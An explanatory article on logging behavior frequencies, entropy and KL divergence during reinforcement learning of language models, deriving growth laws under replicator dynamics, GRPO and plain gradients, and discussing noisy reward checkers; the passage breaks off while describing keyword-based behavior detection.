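# Tracking behavior frequencies, entropy and KL divergence during reinforcement learning of language models

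## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model and what can be logged

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. It produces a response by sampling one token after another. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of text and then, usually, to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) normally comes after these stages. The model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimizer changes the network's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score by checking the final answer or running generated code against tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that RLVR is now a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. Researchers still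 disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new.

In RL, the model is called a *policy*, written π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training changes this distribution by changing the model's weights. Researchers can track the change by logging, at every training step, how often the model shows some behavior, how spread out its outputs are, how far the distribution has moved from the starting model, and how far the weights have moved.

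### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that most methods share. The training program feeds a batch of prompts to the current policy and samples responses, called *rollouts*. A reward function scores each rollout, in RLVR typically with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout did than the average for its prompt. The optimizer then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with negative advantage. The program then samples new rollouts from the updated policy, so the model always trains on its own recent output. The reward therefore can't directly raise or lower the probability of a behavior that never appears in the rollouts.

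Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes the advantage from a group of G rollouts to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take a group of 8 rollouts, of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, with two large pushes up balancing six small pushes down. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks the values slightly, to 1.62 and −0.54.)

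Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes extra weight. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a variant that drops the division, which would give differences of 0.75 and −0.25 in the earlier example. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case.

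GRPO with a single reward at the end assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In its simplest form the update follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The formula has no term for the reason a rollout succeeded. If correct rollouts happen to contain a certain phrase or layout more often than wrong ones, the phrase becomes more probable along with the reasoning, whether or not it helped.

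The full GRPO objective adds two restraints on how much the model changes. The first, clipping, removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, which matters when the optimizer takes several updates on the same rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* took a single update per round of sampling, with 64 rollouts per question. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, weighted by an adjustable coefficient β. Some runs set β to zero, so interpreting a KL curve requires knowing whether the training penalized it.

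### Behavior frequency

The *behavior frequency* at step t is the share of rollouts that show a defined behavior b:

$$\hat p_t(b) = \frac{\text{number of rollouts at step } t \text{ that show } b}{\text{number of rollouts at step } t}$$

A behavior's frequency in the starting model is its *initial frequency*, p0. Measuring it requires a way to detect the behavior. To detect language mixing, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) used a regular expression, a text-matching pattern, that looks for Chinese characters. A behavior such as checking an earlier calculation can be worded in many ways, so human readers or a second model must judge whether it occurs, and their errors affect the measured frequency.

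The measured share is also subject to sampling noise. For a behavior with a true frequency of 1%, a step with 1,024 independent rollouts gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Rollouts to the same prompt resemble each other, so the real error is usually larger. Very rare behaviors tend not to appear in the log. The chance of seeing a behavior of frequency p at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a behavior with a frequency of one in ten thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,024.

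### Token entropy and behavior-level entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. At position i of a response, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi(v\mid x, y_{<i})\,\ln \pi(v\mid x, y_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when two tokens share it evenly. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out that this entropy belongs to a position and its distribution, so the same word can have a high value in one sentence and a low value in the next. The sampling temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the distribution before sampling, enters the calculation too, and curves logged at different temperatures are not comparable.

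*Token entropy*, often called policy entropy, is the average of H over sampled responses. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages first within each response, then over responses and prompts. Pooling all tokens instead gives long responses more weight, and the difference between the two averages can grow if response length changes during training.

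*Behavior-level entropy* applies the same formula to the shares of different kinds of response:

$$H_{\text{beh}} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

The researcher decides what counts as a kind of response. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sort responses by their final answer, with a separate label for incomplete ones. Two solutions that are worded differently but reach the same answer therefore count as the same kind.

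A toy policy shows how the two entropies can diverge. Every response has ten tokens, and the first determines whether the response is a derivation, a guess or a program. In a derivation, each of the other nine tokens is one of two synonyms, chosen with equal probability. In a guess or a program, the other nine tokens are fixed.

| State of the policy | Shares (derivation, guess, program) | Behavior-level entropy | Token entropy |
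|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Derivations take over | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Guesses take over | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Derivations lose their synonyms | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

When derivations come to dominate, the kinds of response become less varied, but token entropy nearly doubles because derivations are the one kind whose wording varies freely. In the last row, token entropy drops by two thirds while the mix of behaviors stays the same. In general, the entropy of whole responses equals the behavior-level entropy plus the average entropy of wording within each kind. Every response in this toy example is ten tokens long, so token entropy is that total divided by ten. Token entropy alone therefore cannot show whether a model has narrowed its range of strategies or only its phrasing.

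### KL from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric. Writing π₀ for the starting model and πₜ for the policy at step t, the form most common in RL averages over responses from the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_t}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

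Lambert calls this the reverse KL to the reference policy. It becomes large when the trained policy puts much probability on responses to which the starting model gave low probability. The opposite direction, KL(π₀‖πₜ), averages over responses from the starting model and becomes large when the trained policy gives very little probability to some of them. In the toy example, the shift to derivations gives a reverse KL of 0.70 nats and a KL of 0.93 nats in the opposite direction. If training removed guesses and programs entirely, the reverse KL would rise only to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, while KL(π₀‖πₜ) would be infinite.

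These values are per response. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\ln \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \ln \frac{\pi_t(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Dividing the KL of a whole response by its number of tokens gives the KL per token. The same shift can look orders of magnitude larger or smaller depending on which is reported, since 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

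Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that the simple average of sampled log-ratios can be negative, although the true divergence never is, because a sampled response may be less probable under the trained policy than under the starting model. The paper proposes computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of the sampled text and adding up the results. This estimate is also correct on average, and its variance is never larger than that of the simple average. *DeepSeekMath* used another estimator that cannot be negative, r − ln r − 1 for each sampled token, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy.

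The reference model can change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the current policy between rounds. The logged KL from the reference then returns to zero at each replacement, while the KL from the starting model does not.

KL also reflects changes that don't affect any behavior count. In the last row of the toy table, every behavior frequency stays at one third, yet KL(πₜ‖π₀) is 2.08 nats per response, about three times its value in the case where derivations take over.

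### Weight change

The last quantity concerns the network itself. If θ₀ and θₜ are the lists of all weights at the start and at step t, the simplest measure is the length of the difference, often relative to the starting weights:

$$\frac{\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

*Update sparsity* is the share of weights that are the same before and after training, which depends on the numerical precision used to compare them. Neither measure translates directly into KL divergence, because a small change to influential weights can alter the outputs a great deal, while large changes can cancel each other out.

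### Sharpening and its rival

The four quantities bear on a dispute about what RL does. The *sharpening* hypothesis is that training moves probability toward behaviors the starting model already produces and adds no new ones. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early version, attributing its gains to boosting correct responses that were already among the model's likely candidates rather than to improving its underlying ability. The rival hypothesis is that training builds behaviors the starting model did not have. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends it by arguing that RL improves the model at small sub-tasks it can already solve sometimes, and that chaining these sub-tasks produces reasoning paths that were absent before.

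The two positions can come close to each other. Suppose a solution needs 20 sub-steps and the starting model gets each right half the time, independently. The model then completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts, so the full solution is practically absent even though each correct sub-step is common. If training raises the success rate of each sub-step to 90%, the model completes the chain 12% of the time.

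The rival hypothesis, that reinforcement learning adds behaviors the model lacked, cannot be literally true. Wu and colleagues observe that the softmax function at the end of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so every finite response the generation rules allow has a positive probability too. They therefore count a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct response exceeds a stated threshold. The dispute is then about how low a behavior's initial frequency must be for it to count as absent, and different thresholds can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

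A common test for sharpening uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines sharpening as training that raises pass@1 but barely changes or even lowers pass@k for larger k. *KARL* (2026) argues that if RL teaches new capabilities, the best result among k attempts should improve at every k. The pass@k definition of sharpening is narrower than the first one because it considers only whether answers are correct. A model could keep the same pass@k but reach its answers by a method it had never used before.

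In some papers, "sharpening" also means raising the starting model's probabilities to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling them, which makes likely responses more likely whether or not they are correct. If a wrong guess has probability 0.6 and two correct methods have 0.3 and 0.1, squaring and rescaling raises the guess to 0.78, whereas training on a reward for correctness would lower it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) treats this kind of sharpening and training for correctness as two different goals. Both are compatible with the broader hypothesis that training only moves probability among existing behaviors.

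Both hypotheses may hold. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RL sharpens existing behavior on tasks where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviors on tasks near the limit of its ability. The choice of starting model also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* proposes that sharpening appears when supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which leaves RL little to discover.

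### Why the path matters

Most comparisons in this dispute are between a finished model and its starting model, so they don't show how behavior changed during training. Suppose a behavior's frequency is 2% before training and 60% after 500 steps. The replicator equation describes steady selection, in which a behavior's share grows in proportion to that share times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the reward gap between this behavior and the rest is constant, the equation predicts a frequency of about 15% at step 250. The same endpoints also fit paths that selection at a constant rate doesn't predict. The frequency could have stayed at 2% until step 450 and then jumped, or reached 90% early and then fallen as a competing behavior became more common.

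A behavior that rises from zero to 30% during training and then disappears has a frequency of zero in both the starting and final models, so comparing only those two would miss it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by comparing successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with the starting model on each question. This reveals any questions that the model becomes able to answer partway through training but later can't.

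Step-by-step curves also show the order of events. They show a behavior's *onset*, the first step at which its frequency passes a stated threshold, and whether token entropy fell before or after the behavior spread. If rewards are also logged, researchers can check at each step whether the behaviors that became more frequent were the ones that received above-average reward. With measurements from only the start and end of training, they can check this only once, for the total change.

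Curves can miss rare behaviors. A behavior that starts at one in 100,000 rollouts can become a hundred times more common before it shows up reliably in a log of 1,024 rollouts per step, and on an ordinary plot it will then seem to appear suddenly. To tell a rare behavior from an absent one, researchers have to draw far more samples from the starting model than a training step provides.

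## What a selection model predicts for each curve

The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes a population in which types with above-average payoff become more common. For a language model, the types are kinds of response to a prompt, their shares are the behavior frequencies, and the payoff is the reward. The equation has an exact solution, so it predicts a specific shape for each curve that researchers log during training. The update rules that developers use differ from the equation, and the difference matters most for rare behaviors.

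### The replicator equation

If behavior k has share p_k and average reward r_k, its share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = p_k\,(r_k-\bar r), \qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$$

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, connect the equation to Hedge, an algorithm for repeated decisions. At every step, Hedge multiplies the probability of each option by an exponential function of its payoff and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As the steps shrink, this procedure turns into the replicator equation. With constant rewards, the solution is

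$$p_k(t)=\frac{p_k(0)\,e^{r_k t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}}$$

The formula assumes that a behavior earns the same average reward throughout training. This assumption fails if the model gets better at performing the behavior, for example by making fewer arithmetic errors in its derivations. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although all prompts share the same weights. It has no counterpart to mutation, so it cannot represent one behavior turning into another.

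### Behavior frequencies

Dividing the solution for one behavior by the solution for another gives

$$\ln\frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)}=\ln\frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}+(r_i-r_j)\,t$$

If there are only two behaviors, the left side is the log-odds of the first. The log-odds therefore rise in a straight line whose slope is the reward gap. In the earlier example of a behavior that grows from 2% to 60% in 500 steps, they rise from −3.89 to 0.41, or 0.0086 per step.

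With more than two behaviors, the log-odds of behavior k change at a rate equal to r_k minus the average reward of all the others. This average increases as the worst behaviors disappear, so the log-odds curve bends downward and can eventually fall. Suppose three behaviors earn 0, 0.5 and 1 and start at 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle one grows to 32% while the worst is still more common than the best, then declines as the best one takes over. A behavior can therefore rise and then fall during training even under constant selection.

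Two behaviors with the same reward keep the same ratio, because the last term of the equation is zero. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) proves for the replicator equation in general that a behavior with a share of exactly zero stays at zero. In a language model, behaviors are rare but never strictly absent, so the relevant question is how long a very rare behavior takes to spread. Under the replicator equation, making it ten times rarer increases that time by only ln 10 (about 2.3) divided by the reward gap.

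### Reward, entropy and KL

Average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward across behaviors, weighted by their shares. Differentiating the behavior-level entropy gives

$$\frac{dH_{\text{beh}}}{dt}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\,r)$$

where the covariance uses the current shares as weights. If the common behaviors earn the most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a rare behavior earns the most, entropy rises until that behavior has become common. Selection can thus increase or decrease the variety of responses, depending on where the reward lies.

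For KL, the solution shows that the log-ratio of a behavior's current share to its initial share is r_k t minus a term that is the same for all behaviors. Averaging over the current shares and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_0)=t\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Early in training the variance has barely changed, so KL grows quadratically, as about ½ Var(r) t². Average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance, so KL should grow at t times the slope of the reward curve. Researchers could check this relation without sorting responses into behaviors.

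KL stops growing when all surviving behaviors earn the same reward. If those behaviors had a combined initial frequency of p0, the frequency of each has grown by a factor of 1/p0, and KL ends at −ln p0. For example, KL ends at 4.6 nats if their combined frequency started at 1%, and at 6.9 nats if it started at 0.1%.

The following table shows the solution for one rewarded behavior that starts at 1% and has a reward gap of 1.

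| Frequency | Time | Log-odds | Behavior-level entropy (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −4.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.40 | −2.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 6.79 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 3.82 |
| 99% | 9.19 | 4.60 | 0.06 | 4.50 |

Most of the KL accumulates while the behavior's frequency climbs from 10% to 90%. When the behavior reaches 10%, ten times its starting frequency, KL is only 3% of its final value.

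These KL values are for the distribution over behaviors. The KL between whole responses equals the behavior-level KL plus the average KL of the wording within each behavior. The whole-response KL can therefore exceed −ln p0 if training also changes the phrasing, as in the toy policy whose derivations stopped varying between synonyms.

### Gradient ascent is not the replicator equation

The optimizer changes weights, and the shares change as a result. A simple model of this gives each behavior a logit z_k, which can be any number, and uses the softmax function to convert the logits into shares:

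$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, calculate what gradient ascent on the average reward does to these logits:

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt}=p_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

The replicator equation would follow from dz_k/dt = r_k − r̄, without the factor p_k. That factor arises because a behavior with a share of 1% supplies only 1% of the rollouts, so its logit gets little of the total update, however high its reward.

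Natural gradient ascent removes the factor. It measures the size of a step by the change in the probability distribution instead of the change in the logits, so it allows much larger changes to the logits of rare behaviors. Barzdukas and colleagues show that it yields the replicator equation exactly. Hennes and colleagues obtain the same effect by leaving the derivative of the softmax function out of the ordinary algorithm.

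Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extra factor using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both show the same side of a coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. The learner can also choose a third action that always loses. Ordinary gradient ascent learns to play heads and makes tails so improbable that its logit hardly changes after the switch. Its total shortfall against the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stays constant. A language model could have the same problem with a behavior that begins to earn reward only late in training, after its frequency has fallen.

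### Growth laws for two behaviors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the case of one good and one bad type of response. Let p be the share of the good type and Δ its reward gap. With the plain gradient,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=[p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta$$

One factor of p(1−p) comes from the gradient of the logit and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in the share. The replicator equation has only one such factor. (Rad and colleagues use a single logit for the two types. Giving each type its own logit doubles the speed, which only changes the unit of time.)

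GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation. If the good type always earns 1 and the bad type 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and the standardized gap is 1/√(p(1−p)). Substituting this for Δ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$$

This is an idealized form of GRPO, with small steps and groups so large that the sample mean and standard deviation are exact. Rad and colleagues find that clipping does not change the formula to first order when steps are small.

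The three laws differ only in the exponent of p(1−p), which is 1 for the replicator equation, 1.5 for idealized GRPO and 2 for the plain gradient. In all three, the frequency climbs fastest at 50%, so they can't be distinguished by an S-shaped frequency curve. They can be distinguished by plotting the log-odds, which gives a straight line for the replicator equation and a curve that is steepest at 50% for the other two. At a frequency of 1%, the slope of the log-odds is a fifth of its maximum for idealized GRPO and a twenty-fifth for the plain gradient. Under idealized GRPO, (2p − 1)/√(p(1−p)) rises in a straight line.

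The curves also differ at the end, when the good type has nearly taken over. The remaining failures shrink exponentially under the replicator equation, as 4/t² under idealized GRPO, and as 1/t under the plain gradient. Doubling the amount of training therefore cuts the remaining failures to about a quarter with GRPO and to about half with the plain gradient.

A KL penalty with coefficient β keeps a behavior from taking over completely. Adding the penalty to the replicator equation makes the behavior's log-odds level off at their starting value plus Δ/β. For a behavior that starts at 1% with a reward gap of Δ = 1, the frequency levels off near 7% when β = 0.5 and above 99% when β = 0.1. Rad and colleagues likewise find a stable intermediate share when they add a KL penalty to GRPO. A frequency that levels off below 100% may therefore reflect the penalty rather than a limit on what the model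 can learn.

### How long a rare behavior takes to spread

Integrating the three laws gives the time a behavior takes to grow from its initial frequency p0 to 50%. For small p0, this time is approximately proportional to ln(1/p0) under the replicator equation, 1/√p0 under idealized GRPO, and 1/p0 under the plain gradient. The next table gives the exact times relative to that of a behavior that starts at 1%.

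| Initial frequency | Replicator equation | Idealized GRPO | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 32 | 925 |

These numbers come from the formulas, not from measurements of any training run. Waits are comparable only within a column, because the unit of time differs between update rules.

The exponent matters to the dispute over sharpening. Under the replicator equation, a behavior found once in 100,000 rollouts takes only two and a half times as long to become common as one found once in a hundred. Under the plain gradient it takes over 900 times as long, so a run of ordinary length would end before the behavior visibly increased. Whether such a behavior counts as present in the starting model may depend on the update rule as well as on the behavior's initial frequency.

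Real networks complicate the calculation. Prompts share weights, so reinforcing a behavior on some prompts can make it more common on a prompt where it is rare. Rad and colleagues leave this sharing out of their analysis. Common optimizers also divide each weight's gradient by its typical size, which can partly offset the small gradients of rare behaviors. The exponent for a real run should therefore be estimated from its curves.

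### Why the commoner of two equally rewarded behaviors wins

Under the replicator equation, two equally good behaviors keep their ratio indefinitely. With gradient ascent the commoner one pulls ahead. Subtracting the logit equations of two behaviors that both earn r gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(p_i-p_j)(r-\bar r)$$

If r is above average, the right side is positive whenever p_i is larger than p_j. The reward reinforces both behaviors, but the more common one appears in more rollouts, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among behaviors with the highest reward, the ratio of a more common one to a rarer one always increases.

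The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues leaves open whether the rarer behavior eventually vanishes. In this idealized model it does, because two quantities stay constant. One, which their proof also uses, is the difference between the values of e^(−z) for two equally rewarded behaviors. The other is the sum of all the logits, since the changes p_k(r_k − r̄) add up to zero. As the logits of the inferior behaviors fall without limit, the logit of at least one of the best behaviors must rise without limit. Only the most common of the best behaviors can do this while the differences in e^(−z) stay constant, so the others shrink to nothing relative to it. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO with several correct types of solution.

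To see how fast this happens, suppose two correct methods start at 2% and 1%, and one wrong method has the other 97%.

| Combined share of correct methods | Ratio under the replicator equation | Ratio under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 50% | 2 : 1 | 6 : 1 |
| 90% | 2 : 1 | 16 : 1 |
| 99% | 2 : 1 | 50 : 1 |

Idealized GRPO passes through the same ratios as the plain gradient, because dividing all advantages by a common standard deviation changes only how fast the ratios change.

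Equally bad behaviors show the opposite pattern. The most common wrong answer receives the most negative reinforcement, so it declines fastest, and the mix of wrong answers becomes more even. Rad and colleagues note that this slows the removal of errors, because many different wrong answers are harder to suppress than one frequent mistake.

Once the correct methods in the example take over, the replicator equation gives a behavior-level entropy of 0.64 nats, the entropy of a 2:1 split, and a KL of −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5 nats. Under gradient ascent, only the method that started at 2% survives, so the entropy approaches zero and the KL approaches −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 nats.

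### A model built as a mixture

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that closely matches the theory's assumptions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions themselves are the same. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then ran RL on questions labeled A and rewarded only correct answers.

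Alice's share rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge it needed, since it could answer the same questions under label A. In preliminary tests with ordinary sampling, accuracy on A doubled from 30% to 60%, as expected if training doubled Alice's share and left her answers unchanged. In a larger version with 20 characters, each of whom answered questions under three of six labels, RL on three labels selected the only character who answered under all three.

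A third version offers a rough test of what happens to equally rewarded behaviors. The fine-tuning data contained three characters that answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. RL on questions dated 2025 rewards the last two equally. If their ratio stayed at 3:1, the 2025 character could reach at most 75%, but it reached 81%. Gradient ascent predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and the fine-tuned model may not have reproduced the 3:1 ratio exactly.

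The researchers built the behaviors in beforehand, so these experiments show that RL can act as selection on a mixture, but not that an ordinary language model is such a mixture.

### Finite groups

The idealized GRPO law assumes very large groups, but Rad and colleagues used groups of 8 in their experiments. A behavior with a frequency of 0.1% appears in only 0.8% of such groups. If it is the only behavior that earns a reward, the other groups contribute nothing.

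When a single rollout among G succeeds, the mean reward is 1/G and its advantage is

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{(1/G)(1-1/G)}}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

A single success in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.94, compared with the 2.65 calculated earlier for a group of 8. In an infinitely large group, a success with a frequency of 0.1% would have an advantage of 31.6. A small group therefore limits the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

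If k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the group raises the behavior's log-odds in proportion to √(k(G−k))/G. For a behavior much rarer than one in G, nearly all of the increase comes from groups with exactly one success, and the average increase per group is proportional to about p√(G−1). The log-odds therefore rise at a rate proportional to p, as under the plain gradient. For groups of 8, reducing the initial frequency from 1% to 0.1% makes the wait about 9 times as long, compared with 3.2 times in the idealized case. This derivation suggests that standardizing rewards helps rare behaviors much less than the idealized law implies, unless the groups are large.

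Sampling also adds randomness. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, the chance variation in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. Even under the replicator equation, drift would change the ratio of two equally rewarded behaviors, and one could disappear by chance. Repeated runs can separate drift from the gradient effect that favors the more common behavior. Under drift alone, a behavior with two thirds of the combined share would replace the other in about two thirds of the runs, and the gradient effect should make this happen more often.

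### When the checker makes mistakes

In a selection model, what spreads is whatever the checker rewards. Suppose the checker accepts a correct response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The average reward gap between correct and wrong responses is then

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. If J is positive, correct responses spread. If J is negative, wrong ones do. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that a noisy checker slows training but does not change the outcome.

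The researchers tested the boundary at J = 0 by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. During training, they ran each solution against unit tests and then randomly flipped some of the results. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each setting five times. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems without flipping any test results. The model solved about 12.8% of these problems before training.

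The gains are another check on the theory. The last column of the table gives the initial learning speed implied by the selection model, relative to that with a perfect checker. The derivation assumes groups of 8 and a one-in-eight share of correct answers on every problem.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Gain relative to perfect checker | Derived initial speed |
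|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −1.58 | −0.08 |

Learning reversed when the true-positive rate fell below the false-positive rate, as the theory predicts. For checkers with positive J, the derived speeds rank the checkers in the same order as the measured gains and are roughly the same size. If the derivation assumed infinitely large groups instead of correcting for small ones, the checker with J = 0.7 and the one that only misses correct answers would have almost equal speeds.

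At J = −0.1, the checker is only slightly misleading, so the model predicts slow unlearning, but accuracy fell almost to zero within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown longer and hit the length limit, where they automatically received a reward of zero. This was the only negative value of J they tested, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the change much better than its predicted speed.

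In the preprint, Rad and colleagues relate the difference between the two checkers with J = 0.3 to the end of the learning curve, where failures should fall as 1/t² if the checker has no false negatives and as 1/t if it has some. The results do not support this, because the checker without false negatives did worse and a model that solves 15% of problems is far from the end of its learning curve.

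In a second experiment, Rad and colleagues trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages for individual tokens. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% when J was positive, stayed at 21–22% when J was near 0, and fell to 1–3% when J was negative. The runs with positive J ended at nearly the same accuracy. This is better evidence for "rate, not fate" than the Python experiment, where the runs with noisy checkers were still behind when training stopped.

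### Predictions to test

The derivations lead to the following predictions for logged curves:

1. **Shape of the rise.** With two behaviors and a constant reward gap, the log-odds rise in a straight line under the replicator equation. Under GRPO and the plain gradient, they rise fastest near a frequency of 50%.
2. **Direction.** A behavior becomes more common when its measured reward is above average and less common when it is below. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, wrong answers spread.
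3. **No new behaviors.** Any behavior that spreads is already present in the starting model and should turn up in a large enough sample from it.
4. **Onset.** Rarer behaviors take off later. A tenfold reduction in initial frequency from 1% lengthens the wait to reach 50% by a factor of 1.5 under the replicator equation, 3.2 under idealized GRPO and about 9 under the plain gradient or GRPO with groups of 8.
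5. **Equal rewards.** Equally rewarded behaviors keep their ratio under the replicator equation, apart from drift. Under gradient ascent the commoner one wins.
6. **Entropy.** Behavior-level entropy changes at the rate −Cov(ln p, r) under the replicator equation. It rises while a rare rewarded behavior spreads and falls once that behavior dominates.
7. **KL from the starting model.** Under the replicator equation, KL(πₜ‖π₀) grows quadratically at first, at a rate of t times the slope of the reward curve. It levels off near −ln p0 per response if training leaves the wording within each behavior unchanged.
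8. **Last failures.** The remaining failures decline exponentially under the replicator equation, as 1/t² under idealized GRPO and as 1/t under the plain gradient.

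## Counting formats and reasoning behaviors step by step

Researchers can test the predictions about frequency curves only if the curves reflect what the model does. To turn the text in a training log into a frequency, they have to decide how to detect the behavior, what to count, which prompts to use and how many responses to sample. Each decision can change the shape of the curve.

### Detecting the behavior

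The easiest way to detect a reasoning behavior is to search for words associated with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, searched for words that suggest a model is reconsidering its answer. Their list includes "recheck" and "another approach", as well as "but" and "maybe", which often appear where nothing is being reconsidered. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, used 13 stricter patterns, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake". They left out "Hmm" and "Actually", and checked the patterns by reading more than 400 responses.

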